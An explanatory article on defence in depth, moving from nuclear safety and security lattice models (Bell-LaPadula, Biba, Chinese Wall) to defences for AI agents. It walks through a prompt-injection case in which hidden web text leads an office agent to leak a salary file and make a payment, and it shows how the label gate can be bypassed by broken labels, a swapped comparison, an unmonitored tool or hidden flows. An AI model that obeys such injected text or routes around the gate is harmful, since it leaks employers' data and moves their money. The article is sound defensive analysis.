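# Defence in depth and load-bearing safety mechanisms: when several security models rest on one mechanism

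## What is layered safety, and what makes a mechanism load-bearing?

Defence in depth is the practice of protecting a system with several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It began as a military idea, became the central principle of nuclear safety, and is now common in medicine, computing and the design of AI agents. Its value depends on whether the safeguards can fail separately. Two safeguards with different purposes may both depend on the same piece of software, so that a fault in it disables both. A mechanism is load-bearing for a safety claim if its failure alone would defeat that claim.

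### Lines of defence in nuclear plants

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian Thomas Wellock traces the phrase "defence in depth" to the French and German armies of the First World War, which dug deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy who took the front line would still not break through. The people responsible for safety at Hanford, where the United States ran its early plutonium reactors, borrowed the military vocabulary. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, backup cooling and power, and a last-resort shutdown device that would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. According to the NRC (2016), its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, held in 1957 that even the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense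 were also breached".

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later turned this into a scheme of five levels, each of which takes effect when the one before it fails. Its safety advisory group set them out in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Conservative design, high quality in construction and operation |
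| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control and protection systems, surveillance |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Engineered safety features, accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Accident management |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

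Levels 1 to 4 exist largely to keep physical barriers intact. In a water-cooled reactor, these are the fuel material, the cladding around it, the boundary of the coolant system and the containment.

The advisory group called the independence of the levels a key element of the whole approach. It acknowledged that a fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the equipment meant to deal with it, which is why plants have fire zones and keep duplicate safety systems physically apart. The group conceded that independent levels may not be feasible for some events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel. The vessel is known to be load-bearing, so designers rely on careful choice of materials, periodic inspection, siting and extra margins of safety.

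Definitions of defence in depth differ on whether the layers must be independent. The glossary entry in the NRC's *Defense in depth* requires "multiple independent and redundant layers", so that nobody relies exclusively on any one layer, however robust. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, found that even within nuclear regulation people had not always used or defined the term consistently. In computing, the standard definition, in *defense-in-depth* by NIST, the US standards institute, describes a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up "variable barriers across multiple layers and missions". This definition does not include the word "independent", so an organisation could satisfy it with many barriers that all fail together.

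A nuclear site may protect against intruders with several layers, such as a perimeter fence, locked buildings and alarmed inner rooms. Olivier Gregoire, in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security*, points out that these layers are not independent, because each one only detects or delays an intruder and so needs a response. If no guards come, a second fence only delays the intruder for longer. The response is therefore load-bearing for the claim that an intruder cannot reach the reactor, however many fences the site has.

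### The Swiss cheese picture and its condition

Most people learn about layered safety from a drawing of Swiss cheese. In *Human error*, James Reason (2000) compared each defensive layer to a slice with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice is solid at that point. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and a hazard passes through all of them.

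Reason, a psychologist, gave two explanations for the holes. Active failures are the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing, alarms that nobody trusts and procedures that do not work, come from earlier decisions by designers, builders and managers, and can lie dormant for years.

The drawing is reassuring only if the holes in different slices are largely independent, a condition it does not show. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes the holes as opening and closing at random, but Reason's own material suggests that they often do not. At Chernobyl, one crew opened holes in several slices in a single night by switching off one safety system after another. Latent conditions are worse in this respect, because a staff shortage can weaken every layer that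 depends on people having time.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) illustrates this with surgery on the wrong side of the body. Its *Swiss Cheese Model* lists three checks against this error: conventions for marking left and right on X-rays, a protocol under which the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a further check of the records and the mark in the operating room. In an emergency, the surgeon may first meet the patient in the operating room, a hurried technologist may mislabel the film, and the site may go unsigned because the patient is unconscious, or be signed in a rush. All three checks can then fail for the same reason, even though different people carry them out in different places. AHRQ adds that this happens distressingly often in health care, and that one layer may be all that still protects the patient from harm. Engineers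 call the failure of several components from one cause a common-cause failure.

Perneger also asked volunteers with an interest in health-care quality what the picture meant to them. Of the 85 who said they knew the model well, 76 agreed that plugging a hole would make the system safer, but only 27 agreed that adding a slice would. Perneger counts both statements as correct. However, whether a new slice helps depends on where its holes are. A fourth surgical check that also needs an unhurried minute would be skipped in the same emergencies as the other three.

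### Goals, models and mechanisms

Safeguards are harder to count in software than when they are a fence and a guard, partly because people use the word "protection" for three different things. *Security Policies*, a survey by Ross Anderson, Stajano and Lee, distinguishes them. From top to bottom, they are the system's goals, the security model and the mechanisms. The model states the goals precisely, usually in a page or less, as properties that the system must have. The mechanisms enforce those properties and may be hardware, cryptography, tamper-resistant seals or a fingerprint reader.

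Their example of a bad corporate policy shows why the model matters. Under the policy, data will be available only to those with a "need-to-know", but it doesn't specify who determines the need or how, so it is only a goal. The military rule that an official may read a document only with a clearance at least as high as the document's classification is a model, because anybody can work out whether it permits a proposed access. The mechanism might be a clerk with the key to a filing cabinet, or a check inside an operating system.

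Goals, models and mechanisms do not correspond one to one. Different mechanisms, such as the clerk and the operating system, can enforce the same model. A single mechanism can also enforce several models. For example, a check that compares labels (marks recording how secret or trustworthy a piece of data is) can enforce both a secrecy model and an integrity model. A list of the models a system satisfies therefore does not show how many mechanisms enforce them.

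### The reference monitor and the trusted base

Computer security has a long tradition of putting the whole load on one mechanism deliberately. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and some of those people would be able to write and run their own programs. A fence around the machine is no defence against a malicious user who is already inside. James Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the proposal of an expert panel: a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

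- nobody can tamper with it;
- the system invokes it on every access, without exception;
- it is small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

The panel applied these requirements to the Honeywell 635, a commercial machine of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system for input and output, and the operating system mostly ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. The operating system was too large to serve as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. Several teams had also broken into it.

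The monitor has to be small enough to verify that it works in all cases, because it is *the* security mechanism of the system. The Air Force panel did not think unsuccessful attacks were enough to verify this, since they leave the security of the system unknown. The panel's approach is nearly the opposite of the NRC's rule that nobody should rely exclusively on one layer. The NRC assumes that any layer may fail and wants another behind it, while the panel wanted one layer that was simple enough to verify.

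Even a perfect monitor depends on things outside itself. The panel's design assumed that the system identifies its users correctly, that locks and guards protect the machine, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. NIST's official definition of the *trusted computing base (TCB)* is narrower and covers the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms inside a computer. Ross Anderson and colleagues also include people, and describe the base both as the components whose correct functioning is sufficient to enforce the policy and as the components whose failure could breach it.

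Those two descriptions agree when there is only one line of defence, but not when a door has two locks, either of which can keep a thief out. One working lock is sufficient, but if that lock alone fails, the other still keeps the thief out. The pair belongs to the trusted base because at least one of the two has to hold, but neither lock is load-bearing.

### One gate, two claims

An office agent, an AI system that runs on a language model and carries out an employee's tasks, illustrates the distinction. It reads private files and public web pages, sends email and makes payments. Its designer claims that secrets do not leave the company and that untrusted text cannot trigger a payment. A single program, the gate, enforces both protections by checking the labels on the data used in every email and payment before it goes out. It blocks an email to an outside address if secret data went into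 the message, and it blocks a payment if text from the open web went into the request.

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads, telling it to email the salary file to a stranger and pay an invoice. This attack is called prompt injection, and the language model may well follow the instructions. If it does, the gate stops the email because of the label on the salary file, and the payment because of the label on the web page. Now suppose that the gate treats unlabelled data as public and trustworthy, and that a routine update breaks the component that attaches labels. The gate then treats the salary file as public and the web page as trustworthy, so it allows both actions.

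The designer was right to list two protections, because they guarantee different things and a customer could want either without the other. But they shouldn't be counted as two layers, because each protection has only one layer and they share it. The gate and its labels form a shared core, the parts on which both security models depend.

A mechanism is load-bearing only with respect to a particular claim. Suppose the company's bank starts phoning an employee for approval before it moves any money. The gate now has a backup for the claim that untrusted text cannot cause money to move, since an attacker must get past both the gate and the employee. The gate has no such backup for outgoing email, so it remains load-bearing for the claim about secrets. A small change in a claim's wording can make the gate load-bearing again. If the designer claims that the agent never *sends* a bad payment order,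 the bank's call doesn't help, because it comes after the order has gone out.

Failure here means that the gate lets through what it should stop. A gate that crashes and blocks everything is a nuisance, but both claims still hold. A claim can also rest on several load-bearing parts. The claim about secrets depends on the gate, the component that attaches the labels and the operating system underneath them, and it fails if any one of these fails.

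### Backups, duplicates and what safeguards share

Engineers call a spare part "redundant" when it keeps the system running after the original fails, but in everyday English a redundant part adds nothing. Discussions of safety use both senses, sometimes about the same component. It is more useful to call a safeguard a "backup" if it still works when the first one fails, and a "duplicate" if it fails along with the first.

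Whether a component is a backup or only a duplicate depends on the cause of the failure. A second copy of the office agent's gate on another server is a backup if the first server is compromised. If the gate's code contains a mistake, the second copy contains it too and is only a duplicate. The IAEA's advisory group made a similar distinction for safety equipment in 1996. Its design principles list redundancy separately from the measures that stop redundant equipment from failing together. Those measures are physical separation and structural protection against hazards such as fire, and diversity against errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. Putting two identical pumps in separate rooms can keep a flood in one room from disabling both, but both pumps can still have the same valve fault.

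Safeguards can share a goal, a mechanism, or a condition under which they fail. Sharing one of these is poor evidence that they share another.

| Pair of safeguards | Same goal? | Same mechanism? | What could defeat both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office agent's two protections | No | Yes, the gate | A fault in the gate or its labels |
| Signing the surgical site and checking the records | Yes | No | An emergency that leaves no time |
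| Outer fence and inner door of a nuclear site | Yes | In part, the guards' response | Guards who do not come |
| The gate and the bank's phone call | Yes | No | Depends on what the employee sees |

The bank's phone call involves a different organisation and a person, and it shares no code with the gate, but its value as a backup depends on the information the employee uses to judge the payment. An employee who looks up the supplier's original contract may well catch a payment that the gate missed. If the employee instead reads a summary that the agent wrote, the hidden text that produced the payment may also have shaped the summary, and the employee will approve it.

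## How can one mechanism satisfy several security models?

The office agent's gate can keep secrets in and untrusted text away from payments with a single comparison of labels. The mathematics behind this comes from the 1970s, when researchers wrote one set of rules for secrecy and another for integrity, which means keeping data trustworthy. The two sets turned out to be the same rules with the order of the levels reversed, so software that enforces one can enforce the other once someone rearranges the labels.

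### A lattice of labels

An ordinary access check decides whether a program may open a file, but it does not follow the contents afterwards. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out which movements of information a system should permit instead. Information flows from *a* to *b* whenever the value of *a* affects the value of *b*, for example through copying, calculation or a message. The model has three main parts:

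- a set of labels, which Denning calls security classes;
- a relation A → B, meaning that information labelled A may flow into a place labelled B;
- an operation A ⊕ B, which gives the label of anything computed from A data and B data together.

Denning makes four assumptions about labels and the flow of information between them. The number of labels is finite. The relation → is a partial order, so A → A always holds, A → B and B → C imply A → C, and flow is never allowed in both directions between two different labels. There is a lowest label, from which information may flow to any other. A ⊕ B is the least upper bound of A and B, which means that both may flow into it, and it may flow into any label that A and B may each flow into.

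These assumptions follow from what it means for information to move. If a program may copy *a* into *b* and then *b* into *c*, it has in effect copied *a* into *c*, so a ban on the direct copy would achieve nothing. If information could flow both ways between two labels, one of them would be unnecessary. The four assumptions also guarantee that any two labels have a greatest lower bound and that there is a highest label, so the structure is a lattice.

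One of Denning's examples is a database of medical, financial and criminal records, where each label is a set of record types. The labels {medical} and {financial} are incomparable because neither kind of record may flow to a place meant only for the other. A report that draws on both gets the label {medical, financial} and may go only to places allowed to hold both.

### Bell-LaPadula: secrets flow only upwards

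Bell and LaPadula (1973) had already begun a mathematical model of a secure computer in *Secure Computer Systems*, written for MITRE, a US research organisation. The model became the standard one for military secrecy. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) reduces it to two rules. Each program *s* and object *o*, such as a file, has a fixed secrecy label L, with the most secret labels at the top.

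- *s* may read *o* only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- *s* may write to *o* only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

The read rule is the familiar one about clearances, but the reason for the write rule is less obvious. Sandhu explains it with three users. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick uses a text editor supplied by Harry, which secretly copies the file into a new one that Harry can read. The permissions don't prevent this, because Dick was entitled to read the file and to share files of his own. If Tom and Dick have Secret clearance and Harry does not, the write rule prevents the theft. An editor that can read Tom's file must run at Secret or above, so it can write only to files labelled at least that high, which Harry cannot read.

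Together the two rules give Denning's condition. If a program *p* reads *a* and writes to *b*, then L(a) ≤ L(p) ≤ L(b), so information moves upwards or stays at the same level, whatever the program does in between. The read rule alone does not ensure this. Denning noticed an apparent gap of this kind in ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system from the 1960s. According to its published description, a process with top secret clearance could write top secret data into an existing unclassified file.

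The write rule applies to programs, not people. Someone with Secret clearance may log in at a lower level and write a public document, because the model relies on people not to leak what they know, and they could leak it by telephone anyway.

### Biba: the same rules with the scale reversed

Biba's model, from 1977, protects integrity. Untrustworthy information must not flow into trustworthy places, although the opposite is harmless. Let I be an integrity label, with the most trustworthy at the top. The best-known version of the model again has two rules:

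- *s* may read *o* only if I(s) ≤ I(o).
- *s* may write to *o* only if I(s) ≥ I(o).

A program therefore reads only data at least as trustworthy as itself and writes only to places no more trustworthy than itself.

Biba's rules are the Bell-LaPadula rules with the inequalities reversed. We can convert one model into the other by defining a new order, ⊒, where x ⊒ y exactly when x ≤ y. "Untrusted" now ranks above "Trusted". Biba's read condition, I(s) ≤ I(o), becomes I(s) ⊒ I(o), and its write condition, I(s) ≥ I(o), becomes I(s) ⊑ I(o). These have the same form as the Bell-LaPadula read and write conditions. The same programs may still read and write the same files.

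Sandhu concludes that the two models do not differ fundamentally, and that a system that can enforce one can enforce the other after a straightforward remapping of labels. Sandhu's lecture slides, *Lattice-Based Access-Control Models*, describe them as "fundamentally equivalent and interchangeable".

### Putting both orders into one lattice

A system that needs both secrecy and integrity cannot use one label for both. To read an object, a program would need a label at least as high as the object's for secrecy and at least as low for integrity, so the two labels would have to be equal. The same would hold for writing, so, as Sandhu points out, no information could move between different labels.

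The solution is to give everything two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity, and treat the pair as a single label. Information may flow from one pair to another only if the rules for both labels permit it. When a program combines data, the result takes the more secret secrecy label and the less trustworthy integrity label. The pairs form the product of two lattices, which is always a lattice, so the composite model needs no new theory. Manufacturers have built it into several operating systems, databases and network products for the military. A recent framework for AI assistants, *enclawed* (2026), uses Bell-LaPadula and leaves room to add Biba's rules on a parallel axis without changing the existing lattice.

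Each part of the label has two possible values, so there are four labels. This table shows where information may flow, and which of the two goals rules out each forbidden flow.

| From ↓ to → | Public, Trusted | Private, Trusted | Public, Untrusted | Private, Untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, Trusted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Private, Trusted | No: secrecy | Yes | No: secrecy | Yes |
| Public, Untrusted | No: integrity | No: integrity | Yes | Yes |
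| Private, Untrusted | No: both | No: integrity | No: secrecy | Yes |

(Public, Trusted) is the bottom of this lattice, since data with that label may flow anywhere. The top is (Private, Untrusted). Any data may flow there, but it may not then flow to any other label.

### The office agent with labels

Suppose the gate keeps a label for the office agent as well as for its data. The agent starts a task at (Public, Trusted). It opens the salary file, which is (Private, Trusted), and the gate raises the agent's label to match. Then the agent reads a web page labelled (Public, Untrusted), and the gate combines the two labels into (Private, Untrusted).

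The gate has to treat every one of the texts as having shaped what the language model writes next, because nobody can tell which ones did. Sandhu applies the same reasoning to ordinary programs, arguing that if we don't know what a program does, we must assume that every possible flow happens.

Destinations have labels too. An outside email address is (Public, Untrusted), because it may receive anything that is not secret. The payment system is (Private, Trusted), because it may hold confidential details but must not act on instructions from untrusted sources. The bottom row of the table shows that the agent can now write to neither, because the email would violate secrecy and the payment would violate integrity.

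A programmer could implement this with two bits. The left bit is 1 for Private and the right bit is 1 for Untrusted, and the gate refuses any transfer in which a bit is 1 at the source and 0 at the destination. The agent is labelled 11, the email address 01 and the payment system 10. One line of code enforces both models, and the programmer does not need to know which bit stands for which goal.

The agent's label changes as it reads, whereas the models as stated above use fixed labels. An agent fixed at (Public, Trusted) could not have opened the salary file or the web page. A floating label lets the agent read and then restricts what it may write. Denning allowed for both fixed and varying labels, and Biba proposed a version in which a program's integrity drops to that of the least trustworthy thing it has read.

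According to Sandhu's slides, a label that only rises is safe on a program but not on a file. If a file's label rises, users with low clearance can no longer see it, and a malicious program can use the file's disappearance as a signal.

Floating labels also block some legitimate work. Once the agent has read both the salary file and the web page, it cannot email a customer, even to confirm a meeting. The company could avoid this by running separate sessions for browsing and payroll, each with its own label.

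### Three ways to break it

Now suppose somebody marks the web page as Trusted by mistake. After reading it and the salary file, the agent is labelled (Private, Trusted). The gate still blocks the email, because the secrecy half of the label is correct, but it lets the payment through. The wrong integrity label removes only one of the company's protections, whereas the broken labelling component in the earlier example lost both labels at once.

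A fault in the comparison is worse. If a programmer swaps its two inputs, the gate checks whether information may flow from the destination to the agent. An agent at (Private, Untrusted) can receive anything, so the gate permits both the email and the payment. Ordinary testing would probably catch this bug, because the swapped check would also stop an agent that has read nothing from emailing anyone outside. A bug that made the gate allow everything would be harder to catch, because it wouldn't block any legitimate actions.

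The agent can also bypass the labels and the comparison, even if both are flawless. A developer might add a tool that fetches any web address, without connecting it to the gate. The agent can then put salary figures into an address that a stranger controls. If it also holds the password for the bank's website, it can order the payment there. Both protections fail because the system no longer checks every access, as a reference monitor must. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) classifies side channels in AI agent defences as failures of this requirement.

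The two protections partly overlap. Both depend on the comparison and on the coverage of every route out. Only the protection of payments depends on the integrity labels, and only the protection of secrets depends on the secrecy labels. An auditor can express the same result as minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of parts whose joint failure defeats a claim.

### The dispute over the Chinese Wall

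Not everyone accepted that the lattice could represent other models. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash presented a rule from finance that they believed Bell-LaPadula could not represent. An analyst who advises companies may open any company's files first, but must not see inside information about two competitors. For example, an analyst who has read one oil company's files may go on to read a bank's, but not another oil company's.

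What an analyst may read therefore depends on what the analyst has already read. Brewer and Nash tried to express this with Bell-LaPadula labels by giving each company its own category and assigning each analyst, in advance, one company from every group of competitors. Three groups of three companies would give 27 possible assignments. But if a colleague falls ill and a manager wants an analyst to take over a client, the manager cannot tell from the labels whether the analyst has already opened a competitor's file. Clearing every analyst for every company would restore the free choice but remove the wall between competitors. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell-LaPadula could model the free choice or the compulsory restriction, but not both.

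*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) replied that Brewer and Nash had used one word, "subject", for both the analyst and the programs acting for the analyst. Sandhu gives each label one slot per group of competitors, which holds the name of a company or stays blank. Data combined from two rival banks gets a special top label that no user or program may hold. The analyst's label starts blank and rises with each new company. But each session runs at a fixed label no higher than the analyst's own, and the programs in it obey the ordinary Bell-LaPadula rules.

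Separate sessions also remove a practical defect in the original model. Brewer and Nash's write rule was meant to stop a malicious program from copying one client's secrets into another client's files, where a different analyst might see them. But Sandhu shows that the rule also stops anyone who has read two companies' files from writing at all. With separate sessions, an analyst can update the bank's files in the morning and the oil company's in the afternoon.

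Sandhu's construction works, but it still keeps the analyst's history, in a floating user label that a system with only fixed labels lacks. Brewer and Nash were therefore right about the fixed-label version they translated. In the later tutorial, Sandhu grants that one could equally say the policy "does not quite fit within a lattice", because nobody may use the top label.

If a bank added the Chinese Wall to a gate that already enforced secrecy and integrity, a faulty comparison would defeat all three models. The wall would also have load-bearing parts of its own, including the record of what each analyst has read and the rule that each person has only one account. Somebody with two accounts could use each to read about a different bank.

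### Roles that do the work of labels

Most companies control access with roles rather than military labels. They give permissions to a role, such as payroll clerk, and then assign people to it. Sandhu's *Role Hierarchies and Constraints for Lattice-Based Access Controls* shows that this scheme can reproduce the lattice rules.

The construction replaces each label with two roles, one for reading and one for writing. A senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. Among the reading roles, Secret ranks above Unclassified, so a session with the Secret reading role can also read unclassified files. The order is reversed for the writing roles, where Unclassified inherits the permissions of Secret, because Bell-LaPadula allows programs to write upwards. Every session must use the reading and writing roles for the same label, and the read and write permissions on each file must also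 be assigned to the two roles for a single label. A Secret session can then read files at Secret and below, and write to files at Secret and above.

The constraint on sessions is load-bearing because, without it, a session could combine the role that reads Secret files with the role that writes Unclassified ones and copy secrets into public files, even though each permission would look legitimate on its own.

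Sandhu also builds the product of a secrecy lattice and an integrity lattice in this way, and concludes that one trusted base can enforce both role-based and lattice-based control. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise role-based access control, Bell-LaPadula and Biba while using a single permission checker for all three. The role configuration also becomes part of the trusted base, because the checker is not specific to any one policy.

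### What the lattice leaves out

The best-known challenge from outside the military came from David Clark and David Wilson in 1987. It prompted a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Their model follows business accounting practice. People may change important data only through certified transactions, which are programs that someone has examined and found to leave the data in a valid state. The system controls which user may run which program on which data. It also enforces separation of duty, so that the person who orders goods cannot also approve payment for them.

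The two models are equivalent only in their rules about information flow, and Biba's rules cover only part of integrity. Suppose the office agent reads nothing but trusted invoices and pays one of them twice. The label check passes because no untrusted information has flowed anywhere. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a program cannot leak a secret it has not read, but it can introduce bad data without reading any. Reversing the scale hides this asymmetry. A language model that invents an account number introduces bad data in this way.

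In 1988 Lee and Shockley each argued that lattice mechanisms could support the Clark-Wilson model. As Sandhu describes their approach, a program has one label for reading and another for writing, and neither has to dominate the other. A certified program could then read unchecked invoices and write to the ledger, which the standard rules forbid, while no other program could do the same. The mechanism thus confines the ledger to certified programs, but it cannot establish that those programs keep the books correctly. That depends on whoever certified them. Separation of duty also needs something more, such as a constraint that nobody may be both purchasing manager and accounts payable manager.

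Real systems need other exceptions. For example, a censor may have to remove the secrets from a private document and publish the rest. In a lattice, if information may flow from Private to the censor and from the censor to Public, it may also flow directly from Private to Public, bypassing the censor. *Using Architecture to Reason About Information Security* (Chong and van der Meyden, 2018) drops that requirement. It proves that, in systems where access control enforces the permitted connections, checking the access settings and separately verifying each trusted component is enough to establish the policy for the whole system. The censor then appears explicitly in the proof as a component on which the claim depends.

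Lipner's attempt to fit a lattice to commercial data processing ran into similar trouble. Sandhu reports that it uses nine of 192 possible labels and exempts the system-control programs from the write rule. The audit trail, to which every program adds entries, ends up at the lowest integrity level, although an auditor would want to rely on it.

Some information escapes through covert channels, which the models do not cover. For example, a program that has read a secret can take up large amounts of memory, and another program can detect this when its own request for memory fails. By doing this repeatedly, the first program can send the second a message. Sandhu says such channels can carry as much as several million bits per second if nobody has tried to limit them. Both Sandhu and Denning leave them outside the lattice model.

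Covert channels mainly threaten secrecy, even though the rules for integrity are the secrecy rules in reverse. An attacker who uses a covert channel to steal a secret controls both the program that sends the signal and the one that receives it. To corrupt a payment through a covert channel, the attacker would need the trusted payment program to interpret the amount of free memory as instructions, which there is no reason for it to do.

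A floating label can also miss information that a program conveys by skipping a step. Denning gives an example with a secret value *a* and two public values, *b* and *c*, which both start as false. The program first sets *c* to true if *a* is false, then sets *b* to true if *c* is false. When *a* is true, the program skips the first step, so *c* remains false and public, and *b* becomes true. When *a* is false, *c* becomes true and secret, and *b* stays false. In both cases *b* ends up equal to *a* but keeps its public label. Denning's remedy is for the compiler to insert instructions that raise the label of *c* even when the program skips the first step.

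These models barely address availability, which is whether a system works when people need it. Sandhu calls availability's relation to information flow "tenuous at best". With floating labels, an attacker may be able to plant untrusted text in something the office agent has to read, so that the gate blocks the agent's payments for the rest of the session.

### A second guarantee without a second layer

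For a company that already enforces Bell-LaPadula, showing that the same gate also satisfies Biba's model is a real achievement, because reversing the scale is not enough. Somebody also has to decide how trustworthy each source is and how much trust each destination requires.

However, the integrity rule adds no layer of defence for secrets. It allows the email, since an untrusted agent may write to an untrusted address. Even if the rule ran on a separate computer with its own code, it would still allow the salary file to be sent.

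The company could deliberately make the two models overlap by changing the label of outside email addresses to (Public, Trusted), because strangers should not be able to insert text into its emails. An agent at (Private, Untrusted) would then fail both halves of the comparison. If a clerk mislabels the salary file as Public, an agent that has read both the file and the web page is at (Public, Untrusted), and the integrity half still stops the email.

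The integrity label now backs up the secrecy label, but only when the agent has read untrusted text. If the agent has read nothing from the web and emails the mislabelled file by mistake, neither label stops it. A faulty comparison would still let everything through, and so would a tool that bypasses the gate. The backup is also inconvenient for the company, because the agent can no longer look something up on the web and email the answer to a customer in the same session.

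## What do the defences around AI agents rest on?

The office agent's gate is a simplified version of software that researchers have been developing since 2023 to protect real AI agents. Some of these systems track labels, some check rules about individual actions, and some divide the work between two language models. But most depend on the same few assumptions, so running two together may add less protection than it seems to.

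### Why the checks moved outside the model

A language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, so when the office agent summarises an email, the model may follow commands in the email as well as the employee's request. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, by LaunchSafe Research, compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of a command before adding the user's text. This works because database languages have a grammar that separates commands from data, which natural language lacks.

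Developers first tried to stop prompt injection at the model, by training it to ignore planted instructions or by adding filters to recognise malicious text. Many of these defences did well against fixed sets of attacks. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks against twelve of them and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, according to LaunchSafe. Attackers also succeed more often when they can try repeatedly. In Anthropic's November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

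Because an attacker will sometimes fool the model, newer defences limit what the model can do afterwards. An agent acts through tools, which are functions such as "send email" or "read file". The model only requests a tool call, and ordinary software carries it out and can check each request first. Hidden text cannot directly influence the check, because the software applies fixed rules and does not interpret the text as instructions.

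### Six designs

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed the Dual-LLM (large language model) pattern in 2023. One model plans the work and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary code passes results between them as named variables, so the planner can tell the software to send a variable's contents to a manager without reading them.

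CaMeL, from 2025, builds on this pattern. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the planner writes its whole plan as a program in restricted Python, which an interpreter runs. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags before each tool call. LaunchSafe reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded.

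*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presented FIDES, the closest of the six to the office agent's gate. FIDES gives each piece of data a secrecy label and an integrity label, combines them in a product lattice, and checks both before each tool call. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), it also uses the Dual-LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted data from lowering the planner's integrity.

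This allows some legitimate work that floating labels would block. Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise three emails and post the summary to a colleague on Slack, a workplace chat service. A simple labelled agent becomes untrusted once it reads the emails, so it can no longer post. FIDES stores the emails in a variable, has the quarantined model put a summary in another variable, and posts the summary. The message contains untrusted text, but the decision to post it and the choice of recipient come only from the employee's request.

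*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of labels. Each rule allows or forbids calling a particular tool with particular arguments, such as sending a Slack message to Alice, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

*RTBAS* (2025) tracks the secrecy and integrity of information, and uses a detector to estimate which information influenced the model's next call. One of its detectors is a language model. In tests against prompt injection, RTBAS skipped calls that broke its information-flow policy.

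FORGE, from 2026, checks each action against rules written in Datalog, a logic programming language. LaunchSafe describes it as a reference monitor that developers can add without changing the agent.

### Reference monitors under other names

LaunchSafe interprets all these systems as reference monitors at the point where an agent acts. Most also prevent a model that has read untrusted data from then authorising an important action, which is similar to Biba's integrity rules. The Dual-LLM pattern does this by separating the model that reads from the model that acts, while CaMeL, FIDES and RTBAS track where data came from.

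Progent fits this description less well. It checks the name and arguments of a call but not where the arguments came from. A rule that allows payments only to one supplier would stop many injected payments, but it would accept that supplier's name whether it came from the employee or a malicious web page.

The systems differ most in how well they protect secrets, whether they can detect hidden flows of information, and how much they rely on a language model to make the decision. The table largely follows LaunchSafe's comparison.

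| System | What decides whether a call goes ahead | Protection of secrets | Hidden flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-LLM | A fixed controller between two models | Partial | Not addressed |
| CaMeL | An interpreter that checks tags | Yes | Its developers demonstrated two leaks |
| FIDES | A check of both labels | Yes | Blocks direct flows only |
| Progent | Rules that a language model writes | Partial | Does not track information |
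| RTBAS | A label check, with a language model as one detector | Yes | Partly covered, by estimation |
| FORGE | Rules in Datalog | Partial | Depends on the rules |

Hidden flows resemble the skipped step in Denning's example, because the agent's choices reveal a secret that it never copies. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can see the order of FIDES's tool calls may learn a limited amount this way. They decided not to prevent this, because that would essentially mean banning any tool that may write to a public place from running after any tool that may read a secret. CaMeL's developers showed that an attacker could make it leak information by triggering an error.

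The same code enforces both FIDES policies, but they guarantee different things. The secrecy policy alone would not stop an injected instruction from triggering an action, but it would limit which data that action could send out. The integrity policy alone would still let the agent send secrets to outsiders, but only on instructions from trusted sources. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when the policy checks were on. With the checks off, practical attacks succeeded against all the designs they tested, so hiding data in variables was not enough by itself.

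### What all the gates take for granted

All of these defences require the gate to monitor everything the agent does. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, which is why Shi and colleagues chose to check them. But the gate monitors only the request, not everything the tool then does. If the office agent has a tool that runs arbitrary commands on a computer, a single permitted call could read files, contact websites and send data. A gate that approves or rejects the whole command may not detect these separate effects.

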